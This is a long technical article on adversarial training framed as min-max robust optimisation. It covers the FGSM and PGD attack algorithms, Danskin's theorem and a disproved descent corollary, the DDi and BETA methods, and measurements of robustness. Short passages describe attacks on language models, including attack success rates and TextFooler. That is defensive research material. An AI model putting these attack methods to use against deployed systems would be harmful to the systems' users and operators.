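# Adversarial training as robust optimisation: the min-max objective in vision, language and other modalities

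## The min-max objective

Adversarial training fits a machine learning model to the worst inputs that an adversary can construct within a stated limit. Researchers developed it for image classifiers and later applied it to text, speech and control. It defends against adversarial examples, which are inputs that look natural, differ from real inputs by a small, carefully chosen change, and make the model give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses this definition and illustrates it with a picture of a panda that a network mislabels after a change too small to see.

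Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different label. The search succeeded on every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. One of their networks misread only 1.64% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, yet changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise almost twice that size caused no errors.

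Ordinary training leaves this gap open because it minimises average loss. In *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019) describe the usual aim as choosing the model with the lowest risk, which is the expected loss over the data distribution. That distribution is unknown, so in practice one minimises the average loss over a training set. An average weights each kind of input by how often it occurs, and adversarial examples almost never occur by chance, so a model can fail on all of them and still have an average loss close to zero. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note that a large enough network can represent a function that resists adversarial examples, but standard training does not require it to learn one.

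Adding random noise to the training images barely helps against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST as a control. Their network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training, and two versions trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. A network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

### The formula and the order of moves

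Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective in the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for its correct label. E denotes the average over pairs (x, y) from the data distribution. The adversary adds a change δ to the input, chosen from the perturbation set S. For images, S often contains every change of at most 8/255 per pixel value. The loss L grows as the model's output gets worse.

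The formula contains two nested problems. With the weights fixed, the inner maximisation finds the allowed change to an example that raises its loss the most. The resulting loss is the robust loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the average robust loss, called the robust risk (population robust risk over the true distribution, empirical robust risk over the training data). If S contains only the zero change, the objective reduces to that of ordinary training.

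The adversary moves second, after the weights are fixed. This matches deployment, where an attacker can study the finished model and its developer cannot respond to each attack as it comes. The order can also change the loss. Suppose the model has a single weight θ, the adversary picks a single number δ, both must lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is (θ − δ)². If the adversary moves second, the best weight is 0 and the loss is 1, because the adversary picks −1 or 1. If the adversary moved first, the model could copy its choice and the loss would be 0.

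Mądry and colleagues call the objective a saddle point problem, though they use the term loosely. A saddle point is a pair (θ, δ) where adjusting the weights θ alone cannot lower the loss and adjusting the change δ alone cannot raise it. Under mild conditions, one exists when the loss is convex in the weights (shaped like a bowl) and concave in the change (shaped like a dome). The order of minimisation and maximisation then makes no difference. A neural network's loss has neither shape, as Mądry and colleagues say, so a saddle point may not exist, and gradient methods are not generally guaranteed to find the best weights or the worst change.

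If the robust loss on an example is small enough, no allowed change to that example can fool the model. This guarantee depends on the exact maximum, which an inner search may not find. If the search reaches a loss of 0.3, the robust loss is at least 0.3, but a better search might find a higher value. This matters for nearly all the evidence on adversarial training.

### From Wald to 2017

Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose papers from 1939 onwards proposed judging a decision by its worst possible outcome. Robust optimisation later developed this rule into a practical method for planning and engineering. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) credits the first proposal to Soyster in 1973, while Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, attribute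 the surge of interest to work by Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and El Ghaoui in the late 1990s. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, describe problems whose data are uncertain and known only to belong to some "uncertainty set". The perturbation set S is an uncertainty set in this sense. The standard reference on the field is the book *Robust Optimization* by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009).

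In classical robust optimisation, replacing probabilities with a set of possible values could make a problem easier to solve. Bertsimas and colleagues describe an investor who divides money among ten risky assets and wants to limit the chance of a loss. Using 300 months of past returns, they solved eight versions of the exact probabilistic problem in about 5.2 hours. When they replaced the probabilities with sets of possible returns, they solved 600 versions in just under ten minutes. This speedup depended on sets and constraints simple enough for standard solvers. Deep networks are not that simple, and their inner maximum generally has no formula. Choosing the size of the set is difficult in both fields, because a very large set gives decisions that are safe but too cautious to be useful.

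Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that training on adversarial examples amounts to minimising a worst-case error, but their own loss gave equal weight to the clean and perturbed inputs. Two papers from November 2015 started from the min-max problem. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) objected that earlier methods were heuristics with no argument that the resulting classifier would be robust. They trained on perturbed inputs alone, and also proposed a variant in which the adversary perturbs the output of an inner layer instead of the raw input. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) derived much the same procedure from robust optimisation, with an uncertainty set around each training example. Both groups solved the inner problem for a linear approximation of the loss.

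In 2017, Mądry and colleagues contributed both a stronger search for adversarial examples, supported by experiments, and a way of sorting the literature. They treat every attack as an attempt to solve the inner problem, and adversarial training as an attempt to solve the outer one. A defence against one attack is therefore training with one approximation to the inner maximum.

### A linear example

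The inner problem can be solved exactly for a linear classifier, so a small example can show every part of the objective. A classifier with two input coordinates and weights w = (2, −1) computes the score w·x and predicts +1 if the score is positive. For x = (1, 0.5), with correct label y = +1, the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the prediction is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y × score)), is 0.201.

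Now suppose the adversary can change each coordinate by at most 0.1. A change (δ₁, δ₂) alters the score by 2δ₁ − δ₂, so the adversary lowers the score most by choosing δ = (−0.1, +0.1). The score falls by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, to 1.2. Because the label is +1, the logistic loss rises whenever the score falls, so this change also maximises the loss. The robust loss is 0.263.

The same reasoning works for any number of coordinates. With a limit of ε per coordinate, the adversary moves each one by ε against the sign of y times its weight, and y × score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The robust loss is therefore

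log(1 + exp(−(y w·x − ε Σ|wᵢ|)))

and the inner maximum has vanished into a formula that one can minimise directly. (Goodfellow and colleagues give this case too, though their formula as printed holds only for y = +1.)

The outer minimisation then takes one gradient step on the weights, using the changed input (0.9, 0.6). With a step size of 1, the weights move to about (2.208, −0.861). Repeating the inner search at the new weights gives a robust loss of 0.207, down from 0.263.

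The worst case depends on the perturbation set. Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, consider an adversary that can perturb the input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. The worst perturbation lowers the score by ε times the Euclidean length of w. With the original weights and ε = 0.1, the score falls by 0.224 and the loss rises only to 0.246.

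The formula also shows why random noise is a poor substitute for the worst-case change. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If all the weights have the same size m, the worst change moves the score by 784εm. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, so they typically move it by only √784 εm = 28εm, which is 28 times less. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and rose to 99% under the worst changes at ε = 0.25.

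The term ε Σ|wᵢ| looks like weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and earlier work in robust optimisation had found similar links. Shaham and colleagues cite least squares with a bounded error in the data, where the worst-case problem becomes the ordinary one plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that the logistic penalty differs from weight decay because it sits inside the loss. It therefore fades once the model classifies an example by a wide margin, while ordinary weight decay applies whatever the margin.

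### FGSM, PGD and the training loop

In a deep network the worst change depends on where the search stands, so one has to look for it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives how fast the loss rises as each coordinate grows. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network, finds it in one forward and one backward pass. Shaham and colleagues explain why the step uses the gradient's sign. Close to x, the loss is roughly L(θ, x, y) plus the inner product of the gradient and δ. If each coordinate of δ may be at most ε in size, the inner product is largest when every coordinate has size ε and the same sign as its gradient. Under a limit on Euclidean length, the step instead follows the gradient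 itself. Under a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, it changes only the coordinate whose gradient is largest in size, or a few that tie.

In the linear example, the gradient is about (−0.365, +0.182), so the signs are (−1, +1) and FGSM returns exactly the worst change. In a deep network it may not. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Networks of the common type consist of many linear pieces joined together, and in that paper's experiments an input and its FGSM counterpart lay on different pieces. The FGSM direction also crossed more pieces than a random direction did. FGSM's success as an attack is therefore weak evidence that networks are almost linear, and a search that can adapt to changes in slope between pieces is appealing.

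Projected gradient descent (PGD) is that search. The name refers to minimising; here it runs uphill on the loss:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Projected gradient descent takes a step of size α, computes the gradient at the new point, and steps again. If a step leaves the perturbation set, the projection Π returns the point to the nearest allowed input. For a limit of ε per pixel, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues start from a random allowed point. On small colour photographs, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they took seven steps of 2 within a limit of 8. Seven steps in one direction would add up to 14, so the projection is needed to keep pixels within the limit.

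Put together, the training loop is short:

1. Draw a batch of examples (x, y) from the training data.
2. For each example, hold the weights θ fixed and choose a starting change δ in S, either zero or random.
3. Run the inner search, for instance one step of FGSM or several of PGD, to raise L(θ, x + δ, y) while keeping δ in S.
4. Compute the average loss over the batch at the changed inputs x + δ, with the original labels y.
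5. Take one gradient step on θ to lower that average, treating each δ as a constant.
6. Discard the changes and return to step 1 until the robust loss stops improving on held-out data.

Step 6 matters because each change to the input is chosen for one setting of the weights. After an update, the previous round's worst input may be harmless, and a different input may now be the worst.

The worst change δ depends on the weights θ, so a small move in θ also shifts δ. The update in step 5 ignores this shift, and Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which doing so is valid.

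Adversarial training takes longer than standard training because each inner step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, in addition to the pass that updates the weights. Shaham and colleagues took one inner step and expected training to take twice as long. With seven steps of PGD, it takes roughly eight times as long.

### Measuring the result

The usual measure for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The result depends heavily on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier had a robust accuracy of 95.6% against FGSM but 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, with the same network and perturbation set. Because an attack can miss perturbations that would fool the model, robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against a perfect adversary.

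Accuracy against a single attack can badly overstate a network's robustness. Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, but tested only against FGSM. Mądry and colleagues replied that an adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier can label. The 70% figure was therefore very little evidence of the network's robustness and mainly reflected the weakness of FGSM. Partly to avoid such misleading figures, researchers on image classifiers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as their standard test. An image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all four.

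Language models need a different measure because their answers are free text and the usual concern is a harmful answer rather than a wrong label, as with image classifiers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack attempt obtains a harmful answer. It rises with the number of attempts and depends on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful, so two rates are comparable only if both match. Like robust accuracy, it covers only the attacks that evaluators ran.

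### What the user must supply

The loop needs four things from outside: a loss, a perturbation set, an inner search and training data.

The loss is usually a surrogate for the number of errors. The error on each example is either 0 or 1 and has no useful gradient, so Huang and colleagues, like nearly everyone since, optimise a smooth loss instead. The common choice is cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct label.

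Step 4 keeps the original label, which is right only if no change in the perturbation set S alters the correct answer. For images, Mądry and colleagues chose S to capture visual similarity and described a per-pixel limit as a first approximation. A set that is too small leaves out changes an attacker will use, while one that is too large includes changes that make the label wrong, as with the grey image.

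Search error occurs when the search misses the worst change near a training example, so the model looks safe there because nobody found the input that breaks it. If the training data omit whole kinds of input, the result is coverage error, which no search around the existing examples can fix. Both errors cause failures in use, but they need different remedies.

None of the four ingredients is specific to images. The training loop will run if a user can define a loss, specify which changes are allowed, search among them and collect examples. Gradient searches also need inputs that can change by small amounts, which words cannot, but a language model turns words into vectors (embeddings) that can. This suggests that adversarial training should work in any modality once the four ingredients are replaced, though Shaham and colleagues mention an early study of music data in which adding adversarial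 examples to the training set did not improve resistance. Any of the four ingredients could have caused this single failure of an early version of the method, and identifying which one takes experiments that vary them separately.

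## Proofs about the training step

Step 5 of the training loop ignores how the worst-case input change depends on the weights, so showing that the update lowers the robust loss requires a proof. A theorem from the 1960s provides most of that proof. Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem than it supports, and other researchers published a counterexample to their conclusion in 2023.

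### Danskin's theorem

Take a single training example and write g(θ, δ) for L(θ, x + δ, y). The robust loss is then f(θ) = max over δ ∈ S of g(θ, δ). John Danskin gave a formula for the slope of such a function in a 1967 book on max-min problems in weapons allocation. It needs three conditions:

- The perturbation set S is non-empty and compact. For images, which have finitely many pixels, compact means closed and bounded.
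- The loss g is continuous and, for each δ in S, differentiable in θ.
- The gradient ∇θ g(θ, δ) varies continuously with θ and δ together.

Let S*(θ) be the set of changes that attain the maximum at θ. Then f has a slope in every direction h, and

f′(θ; h) = max over δ ∈ S*(θ) of h · ∇θ g(θ, δ)

If several changes tie for the worst, the loss under each has its own slope as the weights move along h. The slope of the robust loss in that direction is the largest of these.

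At the new weights θ + th, the maximum is at least the loss under any change that was worst at θ, so f rises at least as fast as each of the tied losses. To prove that f rises no faster than the steepest of them, we choose a worst change at each set of new weights and let t shrink to zero. Because S is compact, some sequence of these changes converges to a member of S, and by continuity that member is a worst change at θ.

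Without compactness, a worst perturbation may not exist. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), the adversary chooses a probability distribution over perturbations, and the space of such distributions may not be compact, so the proof needs extra assumptions.

If only one change δ* attains the maximum, the formula has a single term and f′(θ; h) = h · ∇θ g(θ, δ*). This slope is linear in h, so f is differentiable and its gradient is ∇θ g(θ, δ*). Step 5 computes this gradient, so ignoring the shift in δ introduces no error in this case.

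The linear classifier shows both cases. With weights (2, −1), the only worst change is (−0.1, +0.1). With weights (2, 0), the second coordinate has no effect on the score, so every allowed value of δ₂ is equally harmful. The penalty ε Σ|wᵢ| has a kink at (2, 0) but not at (2, −1).

### A false corollary

Mądry and colleagues claimed in a corollary that, even when several maximisers tie, the negative gradient at any of them is a descent direction for the robust loss, provided that the gradient is not zero. A descent direction is one in which every small enough step lowers the function. If the corollary were true, the inner search could return any of the tied maximisers with a nonzero gradient, and a small enough outer step would still lower the robust loss.

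Their proof sets h equal to the gradient. By Danskin's formula, the slope of the robust loss f in that direction is at least h · h, which is positive, so f rises along h. They conclude that f falls along −h. This follows if f is differentiable, because reversing the direction then reverses the sign of the slope. At a tie, however, f can have a kink and rise in both directions.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example raises the robust loss whatever the learning rate. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, which shares a co-author, Cevher, with that paper, presents a version with one weight, θ. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of 0, so every δ is a maximiser.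 If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, and a step in the corollary's descent direction makes θ negative, which raises the robust loss |θ|.

In that example, θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no step could help. With two weights, the corollary can fail even when a better step exists. Suppose two allowed inputs have losses a·θ and b·θ, with a = (1, 2) and b = (1, −2). At θ = 0 both losses are 0, so both inputs are maximisers. A step of size t along −a changes the first loss by −5t and the second by −t(1 − 4) = 3t, so the maximum rises from 0 to 3t for every t > 0. A step of size t along −(1, 0) instead lowers both losses by t.

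Minimising the maximum loss pushes the weights towards exact ties between perturbations, because the outer step lowers the largest loss until another is equally large. In the earlier game with loss (θ − δ)², for instance, the best weight is 0, where δ = −1 and δ = 1 tie for the largest loss. Cevher also reports that PGD runs from different starting points typically end at distinct perturbations of the same image, with similar losses.

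The corollary is correct when there is only one maximiser, but if another input has a similar loss, it may hold only for very short steps. If the weights in the example are changed to θ = (0.015, 0.0075), the first loss is 0.03 and the second is 0. The first input is then the only maximiser, and a short step along −a lowers the maximum. Any step with t above 0.01 raises it, because the second loss exceeds the old maximum. At t = 0.1, the maximum rises from 0.03 to 0.30.

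Training can still succeed after a bad step. After the step along −a from θ = 0, the second input is the worst, so the next step runs along −b. The two steps move the weights by −t(a + b) = (−2t, 0), which lowers both losses by 2t from their starting values. If the loss is convex in the weights, then by the version of Danskin's theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of the robust loss, meaning the slope of a plane that touches the function and never lies above it. A single subgradient step can raise a convex function, but a sequence of them with suitably shrinking step sizes converges to the minimum. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this is a plausible reason why PGD training works despite the counterexample, but not a proof that it must.

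### The shortest mixture of gradients

Latorre and colleagues proposed replacing the faulty step with Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It uses the convex hull of the tied gradients, the set of all their weighted averages. In the example, these averages have the form (1, 4α − 2), with α between 0 and 1, and the shortest is (1, 0), at α = ½.

The shortest vector v works in general. Every u in the hull satisfies u·v ≥ v·v, since otherwise mixing a little of u into v would give a shorter vector. A small step −tv therefore lowers each tied loss by about t(v·v) or more. If v is zero, as in Cevher's example with one weight, no direction has a negative slope and the step should stop there.

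The set of maximisers may be infinite, so the algorithm works with a sample of M of them. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, set it out as follows:

1. For each example in the batch, run PGD from M different starting points and keep the M perturbations.
2. For each m from 1 to M, compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with every example under its m-th perturbation.
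3. Find the non-negative mixing weights, summing to one, that make the mixture of these M gradients as short as possible.
4. Divide the mixture by its length and step in the opposite direction.

This takes M inner searches and M weight gradients per update, where ordinary PGD training takes one of each. Latorre and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's values using their average and spread over the batch), they found that robustness rose faster than with PGD early in training, and that training was more stable. They also report that PGD training still does better on networks with batch normalisation and ReLU activations, which compute max(z, 0), and that current theory cannot explain why. Both are common in image classifiers, so the correct direction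 has not yet been shown to help on the networks that people mostly train.

In text, DDi at first appeared to do far better. Raina and colleagues ran the inner search over embeddings and trained DeBERTa, a pre-trained language encoder, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Against TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, the DDi model kept 56.5% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for an ordinarily trained model. But the DDi model reported almost 100% confidence in every prediction, which left the attack with hardly any signal about which substitutions helped. Raina and colleagues then rescaled the model's outputs to sensible confidence levels and ran the attack on the rescaled version. On the resulting texts, the original DDi model's accuracy fell to 18.4%.

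The fault lay in step 4. Raina and colleagues applied the same division by length to ordinary training, with no adversary, and accuracy under TextFooler rose to 47.2%, then fell to 18.8% after rescaling. When they replaced the division in DDi with gradient clipping, which shortens only very long gradients, confidence returned to ordinary levels. The normalisation produced the large apparent gain, and there is little sign that the choice of direction contributed anything in this experiment.

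### Kinks and unfinished searches

Danskin's theorem assumes that the loss is smooth in the weights, but a ReLU network's loss is not, because each unit has a kink where its input is zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks make up a set of measure zero, so training will never land on one in practice. This argument is good for points drawn at random but weaker for points an optimiser has selected, since the highest point of a function made of linear pieces can lie on a kink.

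In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) give a version of the theorem for functions with kinks. The set must still be compact, and the loss must also be Clarke regular, which roughly means that its slopes at a kink match the steepest slopes nearby. For example, |θ| is Clarke regular at zero but −|θ| is not. A ReLU network can produce both kinds of kink by subtracting one unit's output from another's, so the extended theorem does not cover such networks in general either.

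Smooth activations would remove this obstacle, but the experimental evidence for them is mixed. According to *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Xie and colleagues argued that smooth activations let the search find harder examples and give better weight updates. Later work found a less clear trend, and ReLU remained a prominent choice for robust classifiers.

The more serious gap is search error, where the inner search misses the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply in this case.

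Liang and colleagues show how badly this can go with a network of one ReLU unit:

min over θ of [ max over −1 ≤ x′ ≤ 1 of max(θx′, 0)² ]

At θ = 1, the worst input is x′ = 1, with a loss of 1 and a weight gradient of 2. A search that starts at x′ = 0 stays there because the gradient is zero. The weight gradient at x′ = 0 is also zero, so the outer step leaves θ unchanged and the robust loss stays at 1. Random starting points only partly solve this, because any start below zero also gets stuck. A uniformly random start therefore fails half the time, and ten independent starts all fail about once in a thousand attempts.

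Real searches are often unfinished too. Liang and colleagues gave one of the attacks in AutoAttack up to 500 steps on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and up to 1,000 steps on 85 images from ImageNet-100, a collection of larger photographs. The step at which the attack reached its best value varied widely from image to image, and they concluded that even these limits could be too low. Mądry and colleagues had trained with seven steps. The image experiments directly measure a separate quantity, the loss that a short search misses.

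Mądry and colleagues give an argument for imperfect searches. If PGD stops at a local maximum, one can choose a smaller set S′ around it within which that point is the true maximum, and apply the theorem to S′. If it is the only maximiser in S′, the step lowers the worst loss within S′. But S′ depends on where the search stopped, and may be a tiny part of S. The argument shows that training makes progress against the attack that found the input, but not that the robust loss over S falls.

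### When convergence proofs are possible

A proof that one step helps is still short of a proof that training as a whole reaches good weights. Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, obtained a convergence guarantee by changing the inner problem. Their adversary moves the data distribution and pays a price for the distance. With squared Euclidean distance as the price, the inner problem for one example is

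max over x′ of [ L(θ, x′, y) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖² ]

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most K. The penalty subtracts γ from the curvature in every direction, so if γ exceeds K, the bracketed function is concave and has a single maximum, which gradient ascent will find. Danskin's formula then gives an ordinary gradient, and if the loss is also smooth in the weights, stochastic gradient descent converges to a stationary point of the penalised objective.

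This version also covers searches that stop before reaching the maximum. If the loss at the stopping point is e below the maximum, that point is within √(2e/(γ − K)) of the maximiser, so a small shortfall in the loss causes only a small error in the weight gradient. Liang's one-unit example lacks this guarantee.

A larger penalty γ weakens the adversary. For example, the loss δ² + δ has K = 2. With γ = 1, the penalised loss is δ²/2 + δ, which grows without limit as δ increases. With γ = 4, it is δ − δ², which is largest at δ = 0.5. With γ = 10, the maximum is at δ = 0.125. The proof covers only penalties large enough to keep the perturbed data close to the original data. It also requires smooth activations, because no finite K exists at a kink.

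Without such a penalty, the strongest results are for linear models. Their robust loss is convex in the weights, and *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* presents algorithms that use this structure to converge much faster than the methods developed for deep networks. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) also studies linear classifiers, using the robust logistic loss from the earlier example. It splits the weights into a large component along one fixed direction and a remainder perpendicular to it, and extends a lemma that Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2018 for ordinary logistic regression.

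Theorists have tried to replace concavity with a weaker condition. A common choice is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, which requires the squared length of the inner gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the remaining gap to the maximum. It rules out false stopping points such as x′ = 0 in Liang's example, where the gradient is zero and the gap is 1. However, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) finds that the standard method is suboptimal under this condition, and cites a 2026 paper by Mourrat titled *PŁ conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*.

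Neither concavity nor PŁ is a safe assumption for deep networks. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) uses adversarial training as its first example, but with one perturbation shared by all training examples. It describes the fully general case as less explored, and warns that algorithms that seek an equilibrium between the two players may not minimise the worst-case loss. This is because an equilibrium holds the adversary's choice fixed while the weights vary, whereas a real adversary moves second, in response to the weights.

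Adversarial training can converge slowly even when its steps point in the right direction. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that it produces larger and more variable gradients than ordinary training, which slows the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The paper proposes a method that limits how much each example contributes to the batch gradient, and proves that the method's convergence rate does not depend on the gradient variance. Long ordinary training without the inner search also looks unattractive. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) proves that plain gradient descent approaches a robust margin slowly in one non-linear network, and it was often even slower in the paper's experiments.

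### From pixels to tokens

Danskin's theorem applies to text as well as images, because it requires a compact set of inputs and any finite set of token strings is compact. The robust loss is then the largest of finitely many losses, one per string, each with its own gradient with respect to the weights. If one string has a higher loss than all the others, the gradient at that string is the correct one for the outer step, under the same smoothness assumption as for images. String length must be limited, because the set of all strings of any length is infinite and may contain no string with the highest loss. A language model's context window provides such a limit.

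The caveat about ties also applies here, and near-ties may matter more. An adversary who can write 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can choose from about 10⁹⁴ strings, many of which could have almost the same loss. Updating the model on one of these may leave the others as harmful as before, or make them worse.

Gradient search over the inputs does not carry over to text, because tokens cannot change by small amounts. The concavity that Sinha and colleagues rely on also has no direct meaning for discrete strings. Trying every string is impossible, and Raina and colleagues judge that even a search for adversarial texts takes too much computation to run at every training step. Many methods therefore run PGD on the embeddings. A closed, bounded region of embeddings is compact, so Danskin's theorem applies there too, but to the loss at the worst embedding in the region. That embedding may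 not correspond to any real text, and an update that lowers the loss there can leave the loss on the worst real string unchanged.

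## Proofs about the loss and bounds on the worst case

Danskin's theorem applies to whatever smooth loss the user supplies, usually cross-entropy, but what matters in use is whether the model gives a wrong answer. In ordinary training, cross-entropy is a safe substitute for counting errors because it is large whenever the model errs, so a low average loss means few errors. An adversary who maximises cross-entropy assumes that a high loss means an error, which is not always true.

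### High loss without an error

In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Robey, Cevher and their co-authors argue that an adversary that maximises cross-entropy may miss an input the model misclassifies. Suppose there are ten classes and the adversary can reach two inputs, A and B. At A the model gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and no other class more than 0.10, so it classifies A correctly. At B it gives the true class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so it misclassifies B. The adversary still picks A, because the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11 = 2.21 at A and only −ln 0.49 = 0.71 at B.

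Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, while an error depends on whether some other class has a higher probability. If the true class has a probability over one half, no other class can exceed it, so a loss below ln 2 = 0.69 guarantees a correct answer. With ten classes, if the true class has a probability below one tenth, some other class must have more, so a loss above ln 10 = 2.30 guarantees an error. Between 0.69 and 2.30 the answer can be right or wrong, and A and B both fall in that range. With 1,000 classes the range extends to 6.91. With two classes there is no such range, which is why the linear example, with its labels +1 and −1, showed no conflict.

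In the defender's side of the argument, Cevher and his co-authors treat cross-entropy as an upper bound on the error, which is 0 or 1. This is wrong with natural logarithms, since B is misclassified with a loss of only 0.71. With base-2 logarithms the loss at B is 1.03, and every error has a loss of at least 1 because the true class then has at most half the probability. Changing the base multiplies all losses by the same constant, so it corrects the proof without changing the worst input or the direction of any gradient.

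Even an exact search for the highest cross-entropy can miss an input that the classifier gets wrong. In an appendix, Cevher and his co-authors give the example of a linear classifier with three classes, whose scores at the point (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the true class is class 1, and the adversary can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97, but the scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. At (0.57, −0.43) the cross-entropy is lower, at 0.92, but the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks class 3.

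The paper's conclusion that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" of robustness is too strong. If the maximum of the cross-entropy over the perturbation set is below 0.69, no allowed change causes an error, as the threshold above shows. The problem remains for examples where the maximum stays high, because training then lowers the loss at inputs like A and may leave inputs like B as they were.

### A separate loss for the adversary

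Cevher and his co-authors propose giving each player its own objective. Write sⱼ(x) for the model's score for class j. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but the adversary maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the true one:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x + δ\*, y) ], where δ\* maximises, over δ ∈ S, the largest value of sⱼ(x + δ) − s_y(x + δ) among the wrong classes j

If the search finds the largest margin, a positive value means that x + δ\* is an adversarial example, and a negative value means that none exists. This game is non-zero-sum because one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss.

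The largest margin has kinks where two wrong classes tie, so the attack, called BETA (for "best targeted attack"), handles the classes one at a time:

1. For each wrong class j, choose a starting change δⱼ.
2. Take gradient steps on δⱼ to raise sⱼ − s_y, returning to the perturbation set after each step.
3. Compare the final margins and keep the change with the largest.

BETA adversarial training uses this attack to find δ\*, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights to lower the cross-entropy at x + δ\*. Choosing δ\* to maximise the margin corrects the adversary's objective, but Danskin's theorem no longer covers the weight update, because it requires δ\* to maximise the same loss that the update lowers. A small shift in δ\* can now change the cross-entropy at first order, and the gradient leaves this effect out.

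Cevher and his co-authors trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. They compared BETA with PGD training and two of its variants, TRADES (explained below) and MART. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under APGD, a form of PGD that adapts its step size and is one of the attacks in AutoAttack. "Best" is the checkpoint that scored highest on held-out data during training, and "last" is the final checkpoint.

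| Training method | Clean, best (%) | APGD, best (%) | APGD, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80 | 45.00 | 42.90 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

At the same number of steps, BETA's best checkpoint is as robust as PGD's and slightly more accurate on clean images. Its clearer advantage is that its robustness barely declines by the end of training, whereas the other methods show the decline known as robust overfitting. However, with ten classes, BETA runs its ten steps separately for each of the nine wrong classes, so its inner search takes about nine times as much computation as PGD's. If the mismatch between loss and error were the main reason networks stay vulnerable, one would expect correcting the adversary's objective to improve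 robustness more than this.

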